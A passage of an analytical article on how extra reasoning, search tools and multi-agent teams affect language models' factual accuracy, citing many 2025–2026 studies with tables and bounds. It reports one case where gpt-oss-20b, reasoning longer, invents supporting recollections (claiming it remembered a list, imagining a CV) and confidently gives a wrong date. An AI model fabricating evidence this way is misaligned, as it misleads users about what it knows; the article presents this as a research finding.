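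The two Gemini 2.5 models were the main exception. They gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. But the smallest budget often cut their reasoning short. One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as moving her birth to 1958 and then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it finished the calculation and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens did not improve SimpleQA scores further.

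Majority voting over up to 15 answers per question also helped little. For most of the five models tested this way, it was no more accurate than a single answer. Voting had helped o1-preview on medical exams, but it can't help much if most of the answers lack the fact.

### More thinking, more wrong answers

The share of wrong answers often rose with longer reasoning, even where accuracy stayed flat. On SimpleQA, it rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as the model's reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

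To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong at high effort but not at low effort. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of these were questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, made fewer errors when they thought for longer, but mostly because they declined more often. In about nine out of ten cases where one of them avoided an error on SimpleQA, it said "I don't know" rather than giving the right answer. The extra thinking mostly changed whether the models attempted an answer.

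Longer reasoning can lead a model to make up support for a guess and then give that guess as its answer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, and declined to answer. At high effort, it settled on 2005, wrote that it recalled reading his name in that year's list, and imagined what his CV might say. It then gave 2005 as its answer, but the correct year is 1993.

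Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also found that on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long and the wrong answer probably came later in absolute terms.

### Why thinking alone cannot add a fact

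Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with the data processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela applied to teams of agents. For a given question, A is the right answer, W is the trained model, T is everything the model writes while working on the question, and R is its final response. As before, I is mutual information, here measured for someone who knows only the question.

The argument has three steps:

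1. The truth can influence the model only through training, which is over before anyone asks the question.
2. Each new piece of the transcript depends on the question, the text so far and the model. Nothing in this process consults the truth again, so T can carry no information about A that W lacks.
3. The final response comes from the question and the transcript, so R can carry no information about A that T lacks.

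The four therefore form a chain, A → W → T → R, and

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; W).

The proof holds however the reasoning is organised. It covers one long chain of thought, a vote among thousands of samples, and any exchange among copies of the same model, as long as no information comes in from outside.

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this ceiling on information into a floor under the error rate. If there are m equally likely answers, and a refusal counts as an error, then

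P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(A; W) + ln 2) / ln m.

Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers. Identifying the correct one takes ln(1,000), or about 6.91, nats of information (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the model has none of that information, its error rate is at least 1 − 0.69/6.91, or about 90%. The bound is loose, since pure guessing would fail 99.9% of the time.

With 3.45 nats, half of what is needed, the floor on the error rate drops to 1 − 4.14/6.91, or about 40%. The actual error rate depends on the form the information takes. If training had a 50% chance of storing the fact perfectly and otherwise stored nothing, the model would be wrong about half the time. If training had only narrowed the 1,000 answers to 32 equally likely ones, the model would hold about the same amount of information but be wrong 97% of the time.

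The bound also limits how well a model can do by answering more questions. With 3.45 nats per question, accuracy can't exceed 60%, so a model that attempts 90% of the questions must get at least 30% of all the questions wrong. Errors therefore rise if longer thinking leads a model to attempt more questions without getting more right. Zhao and colleagues observed this increase in attempts, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

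The worked example rules out outside sources and assumes what Zhao and colleagues call arbitrary facts, where every candidate answer is equally likely and the answers to other questions offer no clue. Birthdays come close to this. Other facts are easier to guess. For example, someone who knows when a scientist did their main work can narrow down the year of an award. The chain of inequalities still holds for such facts, but the error floor is lower when some answers are more likely than others.

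Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many nats of information any real model has about any real question. Their theorem explains why accuracy must level off, but it can't predict where.

### Some thinking still beats none

When a model performs far below its ceiling, more thinking can help if the model is limited by compute, but not if it is limited by missing information. Many questions involve both limits. For the Pink Floyd question, a model has to know when Picasso died and when the albums came out, and then match the dates.

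All the experiments so far compared some reasoning with more reasoning. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues compare a little reasoning with none or almost none. The table gives their results on SimpleQA and the share of attempted questions that each model got right, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct, no thinking | Correct, some thinking | Correct when attempted, no thinking | Correct when attempted, some thinking |
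|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-5 doubled its score with fewer than 500 tokens of thinking and became much more reliable on the questions it attempted. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nearly 10 points, almost entirely by attempting more questions. The small Qwen models gained nothing on SimpleQA, though they gained 9 to 10 points on FRAMES. They probably lack most of the facts needed to answer SimpleQA questions.

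So the paper's title is right about longer thinking but too strong as a claim about thinking in general. Some of GPT-5's gain probably came from better recall, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not state directly. The pattern across models also fits the early rise in the toy model, where a procedure helps a model more when the model knows more.

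Accuracy does not level off so soon in a newer model family. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, gives scores on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. V4-Pro scored 45.0% without thinking, 46.2% at high effort and 57.9% at maximum effort. The smaller V4-Flash scored 23.1%, 28.9% and 34.1% at the same settings. These results suggest that the flat curves of 2025 were not universal. They don't contradict the theorem, since the models may have held the extra facts all along.

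The DeepSeek results call for some caution because they give accuracy but not refusal rates, which can vary widely between models. When Epoch AI gave models just the question for its *SimpleQA Verified* leaderboard, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch started telling models that a guess was better than no answer, and average refusals fell from 15% to under 1%. If maximum effort made DeepSeek's models more willing to guess, some of their improvement might come from guessing rather than better recall.

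### The same model with a search tool

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of extra thinking when the model could look up new facts. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search. A typical question combines several obscure clues. In one, the model has to name the film discussed in a 2023 article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

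Without the search tool, GPT-5 mini's accuracy stayed the same when it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and its rate of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. With the tool, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%.

In the theorem's terms, the search tool raises the ceiling from what the model knows to what the model and the documents contain together. Zhao and colleagues treat the case with search as compute-limited. However, a model that works longer can also run more searches, so some of the 11.8 points may have come from finding more documents. Giving the model the same documents at every effort level would separate this effect from that of extra reasoning. Either way, the benefit of extra reasoning depended on access to information.

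### Do models that know more gain less from search?

Newer models know more facts. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, so perfect search could add at most 45.5 points to the older model's score and 27.9 to the newer one's. But the newer model was also better at searching. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the part of Google's FACTS benchmark that tests memory, and 55% fewer on the part that allows search.

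When the facts are old enough to be in the training data, search can help a model less because it already knows some of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models with and without tools on BrowseComp, the web-browsing benchmark on which BrowseComp-Plus is based. It counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools but gained 49.4 points, so with tools the two models scored about 73% and 70%.

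*DeepSeek-V4* also reports a smaller gain from tools for a model with a higher score without them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Tools added 17.6 points for Kimi K2.6, which scored 36.4% without them, and 7.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 44.4%. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that gets lucky without tools has a higher baseline and so a smaller measured gain. Within DeepSeek's own model family, tools added between 10 and 11 points at every size and effort level tested, although scores without tools ranged from 29.4% to 37.7%.

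*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no steady relationship between a model's strength and how much web search helped it. The benchmark has 899 multiple-choice questions from 261 academic fields. Web search added 4.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.8 for the stronger GPT-5.4 at medium effort, but 5.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest without search. Each model used its own company's search tool, so Gemini's larger gain could come from a better search tool as easily as from a better model.

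Training knowledge offers almost no help with new facts. LiveBrowseComp includes 335 questions that depend on little-known facts published in the previous 90 days. Every model tested scored below 2% without search, while scores with search ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. People solved about the same share of these questions as of the older ones, so the new questions were probably not harder to research.

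*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because its models checked claims with similar accuracy without search. Search added 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 42.1 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. As in the toy model, the gain from search can grow with capability when stronger models know little more than weaker ones without it.

Extra information can make small models less accurate. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ordinary search results lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 51.2 points on questions it had answered correctly without them, and raised it by 8.0 points on the rest. Only 18.5% of the questions were in the first group, so the net loss was 3.0 points. With passages chosen to contain the answer, the model gained 4.2 points overall.

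Stronger models also depend on good search results. In another LiveBrowseComp experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. All six models did worse than without search, and their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. In ordinary searches, the models based more than half of their queries on their own guesses instead of something they had found. Knowledge therefore helps a model search, because the model can use a good guess to decide what to look for.

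Finished products differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of knowledge. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own models, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and varied how much text each was trained on. Whether the gain from retrieved passages shrank depended on how they measured it. On most benchmarks, the passages raised the probability of the right answer more for smaller, less-trained models. But on multiple-choice tests, larger and better-trained models generally gained more in accuracy. A passage may greatly raise the probability that a weak model gives to the right answer, yet still leave a wrong option more probable.

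Whether the gain shrinks also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave small models passages that contained the answer and found that accuracy rose 4.4-fold for the smallest model, 3.2-fold for the middle one and 2.6-fold for the largest. A smaller ratio can still be a larger gain in points. A 4.4-fold rise from 10% to 44% adds 34 points, while a 2.6-fold rise from 30% to 78% adds 48.

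Singh and colleagues also tested retrieval from documents that the models had already seen in training. For models with at least 728 million parameters, this gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving from unseen documents, measured by the probability of the right answer. Most of what search supplied was therefore training text that the models had either failed to store or could not recall.

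## Facts a model stores but cannot readily recall

The main objection to treating every factual error as missing knowledge is that the model may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. Ordinary benchmarks count both cases as the same error. The difference matters for scaffolds because thinking might help a model recall a fact it has stored.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research, tries to separate facts a model never stored ("empty shelves") from facts it stored but fails to recall ("lost keys"). The researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each fact, and tested 13 models on it.

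### One fact taken through the tests

One of the facts is that three former members of the Scottish band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

To test whether a model has stored this, the researchers give it the Wikipedia text that comes before Paterson's name and ask it to continue. A model trained for conversation might continue differently, so they also give it the same text followed by a direct question about the bassist's name. The model has to respond to both without thinking first, because otherwise it might work out the answer from other facts.

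To test recall, they remove the passage and ask four questions. In two, they ask who the bassist was, once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language. In the other two, they name Paterson and ask which band he helped to form. The last four of the ten tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two tests with the passage. It counts as known only if the model passes all four questions without the passage. The researchers ask those four questions both with and without thinking to identify facts the model knows only when it thinks.

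A fact counts as stored after at least one success, which is enough to show that it is somewhere in the weights, but counts as known only after all four, because reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone words the question. These different thresholds also create part of the gap between storage and recall. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, it would appear to store 99% of the facts and know only 66% of them.

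### How much the models stored and recalled

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had stored but failed to recall 26% of the facts, and GPT-5 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. The models trained to reason used thinking to recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts that tested as not stored.

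Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored most rare facts but recalled them less often than popular ones. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. The model had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the stored facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones directly and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

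Questions that reverse the order of the Wikipedia text show a similar pattern. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original order and 74.0% when asked in reverse. Thinking cut this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any model, which suggests that the models had learned the link in both directions. This is weaker evidence than recall, since a model can choose correctly by ruling out the other options.

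Under the strict definition, which requires passing all four questions, GPT-5 succeeded on only about 65% of the facts it had stored, well below its score in either direction alone. Someone who asks one ordinary question about each fact would therefore see fewer failures than the headline figures suggest.

With thinking, the models trained to reason became more consistent, answering more questions correctly on nearly every attempt. If thinking had helped only by making the answers more varied, so that one of them was more likely to be right, the models should have become less consistent. Gemma 3 has no such training, and at its three larger sizes a step-by-step prompt increased the number of questions answered correctly at least once but reduced the number answered correctly nearly every time. Reliable recall may therefore depend on training to reason, although the model families differ in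 other ways too.

### The same model with reasoning switched on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why thinking helps. They tested three models whose reasoning can be switched off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge, with reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions such as who wrote a given book.

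They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both benchmarks. The gap between models with and without reasoning often widened as the number of samples grew, whereas it should have closed if reasoning only made already likely answers more likely. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score.

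Gekhman and colleagues call the additional answers "effectively unreachable" without reasoning. A hundred samples can't quite establish that, because an answer with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each sample would still be missing from all 100 of them 61% of the time.

The models' gains from reasoning didn't come from breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and the researchers found no sign that reasoning helped more on the rest, though there were few of those.

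### Filler, related facts and invented facts

One possible explanation is that writing more text gives the model more computation, since each new token requires another pass through the network regardless of its content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain.

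With its own reasoning, the model scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions. Meaningless filler therefore provided most of the gain for a single answer, but it fell short of real reasoning on pass@k. In 2022, a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's results on arithmetic problems. Gemini may have learned to use the extra computation during its training in reasoning, but the tasks were also different.

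More filler was not always better. On SimpleQA Verified the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens and declined at 4,096 and beyond.

The content of the reasoning also helped. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. Given the same amount of filler instead, it named the seventh king.

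Across both benchmarks, short lists of facts like this recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. The lists could mention the right answer if they did not link it to the question, and that mention alone might have given the answer away. But when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the lists still did considerably better than filler.

The model writes these facts from memory, so some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

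Much of that difference probably comes from hard questions, which produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, the difference was smaller but did not disappear. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because poor recall may cause both.

Keeping only the traces that stated some facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified slightly, from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. The second method needs a fact-checker with web search, so its gain comes partly from information from the web, not just from better use of the model's memory.

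### Does thinking help stronger models less?

Gekhman and colleagues also found that reasoning gave a smaller relative benefit in more capable models. They suggest that stronger models are better at using their knowledge without reasoning, as the fading claim predicts. The finding is direct evidence for the claim because each model had the same knowledge with and without reasoning.

However, the finding rests on only three models, and only two of them belong to the same family. It also depends on the measure, which is

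Ω = Σ k × (ON − OFF)/OFF ÷ Σ k,

where ON and OFF are the pass@k scores with and without reasoning, and the sums run from k = 1 to 100. The weighting means that about three-quarters of the result comes from scores with more than 50 samples. Dividing by OFF also favours models that start low, as any gain measured as a ratio does.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of the trend in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. They compared five sizes of Qwen3 with and without thinking on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table shows the share of all questions where thinking changed the answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The gains are calculated from their figures.

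| Size | Right without thinking | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 | 0.34 |
| 4B | 39.8% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 | 0.26 |
| 8B | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| 14B | 59.1% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 | 0.16 |
| 32B | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 | 0.17 |

The gain from thinking fell by about half between the smallest model and the 8B model, even when measured in log-odds, so the ceiling on scores does not explain the decline. The gain barely changed from 8B upwards. Thinking also replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5% to 8% of questions. The reasoning in these cases often contained doubts such as "But wait", though some of the changes may be random variation between answers.

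WikiProfile suggests a different conclusion. It provides real values for the toy model's three quantities: k is the share of facts a model has stored, r is the share of those it recalls directly, and s is the share of those it recalls directly or with thinking. The gain is again k(s − r). The values in this table come from the published results for eight of the 13 models.

| Model | k | r | s | Gain in points |
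|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 14.9 |

These gains are somewhat too high because they don't account for facts that a model recalled when answering directly but failed to recall with "thinking". For Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, "thinking" was only a prompt to reason step by step.

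The gain from thinking was larger for the bigger Gemma model, which had stored more facts. It was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, as in Gekhman and colleagues' results, but slightly larger again for Gemini 3 Pro. It differed little between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. So the gain in recall from thinking does not steadily shrink as models improve. The strongest models had stored nearly every fact in the test, yet they still gained more from thinking than Gemma did.

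### Training a model to recall better

If training in reasoning already taught models to recall stored facts well, asking them to think step by step should not improve their recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested this on four reasoning models. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. On competition mathematics, it lowered three models' scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

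Ma and Hewitt conclude that models have learned to reason well about mathematics, but not about what they remember. The evidence for this contrast is weak. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four models, also gained 1.2 points in mathematics, slightly more than it gained on either set of factual questions. The gains in recall are also much smaller than the gains from reasoning itself. Turning on reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%, and the additional prompt raised it only to 61.2%.

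Training improved accuracy far more than the step-by-step prompt did. Ma and Hewitt rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to TriviaQA questions, and its accuracy on new questions from the same set rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Before training, the model answered that Canada had never had a woman prime minister, but afterwards it named Kim Campbell. Its reasoning was only slightly longer after training, and it often reached the right answer sooner rather than reasoning more deeply. The step-by-step prompt still added 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on Natural Questions, so training had not fully replaced it.

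In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to recall facts without written reasoning, rewarding them for correct direct answers. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points, more than the same models had gained before this training from step-by-step prompting or from a vote among 32 answers. This is a case of absorption, because after training the models could do in one step some of what had previously required extra computation.

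Larger models gained about as much from this training as smaller ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, it added 12.7 points at 7B, 16.6 at 14B, 14.1 at 32B and 15.0 at 72B. If larger models recalled nearly everything they had stored, these gains should have shrunk with size.

### How this fits with the information limit

None of these results violates the information bound, which depends on everything the weights hold about an answer, including what the model can't easily recall. In the filler experiment, the clearest example, "Let me think." contains no information about inventors or kings, so the additional right answers must have come from what the model had already learned.

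The gains from thinking over not thinking are also compatible with the flat curves that Zhao and colleagues found for longer thinking. If a little thinking is enough to recall most of the facts that thinking can recover, more thinking will add little.

Under the bound, a model still cannot recall a fact that left no trace in its weights, but it is hard to tell which facts left none. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Of the questions where all 128 were wrong, the trained models later answered 6% to 13% correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but repeated failure does not prove that a fact is absent.

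We can't tell from WikiProfile how often models lack facts in general, because it covers only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. Its figure of 95% to 98% is weak evidence about facts from more obscure sources.

On SimpleQA's obscure questions, Yang and colleagues' models initially answered 4% to 5% correctly and made no meaningful progress with training. Ma and Hewitt's model rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The models could have lacked the facts, or, as Yang and colleagues explain their own result, they could have answered correctly too rarely for the rewards to teach them anything.

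## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

A team of agents without outside sources has the same information limit as a single agent, but it could make better use of the model's knowledge. One agent may catch another's mistake, and agents that each handle part of a task have less information to track. But a team uses more computation, and messages between agents can lose information that a single agent would have kept.

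### Smaller gains with a newer model

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three well-known team designs still helped a newer model. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as architect and engineer. Self-collaboration splits a coding task between an analyst, a coder and a tester. In the debate design, several solvers work on a mathematics problem, and a summariser sends them a digest of their answers for another round. The inventors of these designs had reported results with ChatGPT, and Gao and colleagues ran them on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the scores for one agent and for the team, and the gains calculated from them.

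| Design and benchmark | ChatGPT | Gain in points (log-odds) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gain in points (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 20.7 (1.26) | 90.2% → 93.2% | 3.0 (0.40) |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP (short programs) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 16.0 (0.67) | 79.6% → 80.8% | 1.2 (0.08) |
| Debate on GSM8K (arithmetic) | 77% → 85% | 8 (0.53) | 93.8% → 94.6% | 0.8 (0.15) |

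All three gains fell sharply in log-odds as well as in points, so the ceiling on scores does not explain the decline. However, the ChatGPT figures come from the designs' inventors, and Gao and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage reported for self-collaboration. They rewrote its prompts and dropped the tester, which did little for accuracy. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be due to an original gain that was smaller than reported.

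Gao and colleagues also compared one agent and a team question by question. On about 80% of questions, both were right or both were wrong. When they moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, both set-ups solved more questions, but the number that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved each stayed about the same. The team's net gain is the difference between those two numbers, so it can't have changed much between these two models.

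The team still had a clear lead on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 25.0% to 38.3% but used about 20 times as many tokens. Debate also caused solvers to abandon some correct answers. In one transcript, a solver found the right answer, 55, but the summary sent to the next round included only the fact that the solvers disagreed, and the same solver then changed its answer to 28.

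### Five ways to organise the work

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a preprint from Google and MIT. They tested five architectures:

- A single agent works alone.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out work to three sub-agents, then checks and combines what they return.
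- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents also send some messages to each other.

They ran these with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. Four benchmarks used all nine models, and two used eight. Kim and colleagues kept the task prompts and tools the same across architectures and tried to match the computation.

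The table shows average success rates on the six benchmarks. Figures marked "about" come from published percentage changes.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research in documents | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
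| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The preprint's best-known figures, a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis and a loss of 70.0% on sequential planning, are relative changes. In percentage points, the centralised team gained 28.2 on Finance-Agent and the independent team lost 39.8 on PlanCraft.

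This range reflects the structure of the tasks, since the same nine models produced both extremes. A question about a company merger splits into parts. One agent can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the likely effect on operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the stone to the crafting grid, and craft. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes a moment, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

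The best coding agents also lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs on one job, according to Diyi Yang, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict each configuration's success rate. Its 19 predictors include the number of agents, the single agent's success rate on the same benchmark, and the product of the two. The product has a negative coefficient (−0.236), so extra agents help less where a single agent already does well. This effect cancels the small positive coefficient for the number of agents (0.040) when the single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Above that point, the regression predicts that extra agents tend not to help.

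Kim and colleagues tested the threshold on 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

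The regression explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version with only a general capability score, the number of tools and the number of agents explains almost as much (R² = 0.360). The full version is better at ranking architectures within a benchmark, where it picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out. But it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each of three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus.

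The threshold concerns capability only in the sense of how often a model succeeds at a particular task, which depends on the task's difficulty as well as the model's general strength. The regression has no term that tests whether generally stronger models gain less from extra agents. The closest terms combine general capability with how efficiently or how densely agents communicate, and neither differs significantly from zero.

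The three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all have a higher general capability score than any of the original nine. On BrowseComp-Plus, their average success rate was 38.3% with a single agent and 46.0% with a decentralised team, a gain of 7.7 points. The original nine gained 2.9 points from the same kind of team on the same benchmark. The newer models' gain was also larger in log-odds, at 0.32 compared with 0.13. So a team can help stronger models more, at least on a task that they still fail more than half the time.

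### How discussion can lower accuracy

*PACE* gives a simple formula for why discussion might help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that each agent is right with probability p before a round of discussion. Let a be the chance that the round corrects an agent that was wrong, and b the chance that it misleads an agent that was right. The round then changes average accuracy by

(1 − p)a − pb.

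Suppose discussion corrects 20% of the agents that start out wrong (a = 0.2) and leads 10% of those that start out right to a wrong answer (b = 0.1). If half the agents start out right (p = 0.5), discussion raises accuracy by 5 points, because 10% of all agents are corrected and 5% switch to a wrong answer. If 80% start out right (p = 0.8), it lowers accuracy by 4 points, because only 4% are corrected and 8% switch to a wrong answer, even though a wrong agent is still twice as likely to be corrected as a right agent is to switch.

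The break-even point is p = a/(a + b), which in this example is 67%. Further rounds bring accuracy closer to that level from either side. A team that starts at 50% rises to 55% and then 58.5%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76% and then 73.2%.

This shows how teams could stop helping as models improve, but the break-even point need not be 45%. It would be 45% only if discussion misled right agents at a slightly higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. Better models may also be better at recognising a good argument, which would raise a and lower b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.02, a round of discussion would add 4.4 points even at p = 0.8. A reliable outside check, such as running a program's tests, can push the break-even point towards 100% by rejecting changes that make an answer worse.

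The formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right, and it tracks the average agent rather than a final vote. It also describes agents that all answer the same question, so it has little bearing on the finance teams, whose members researched different things.

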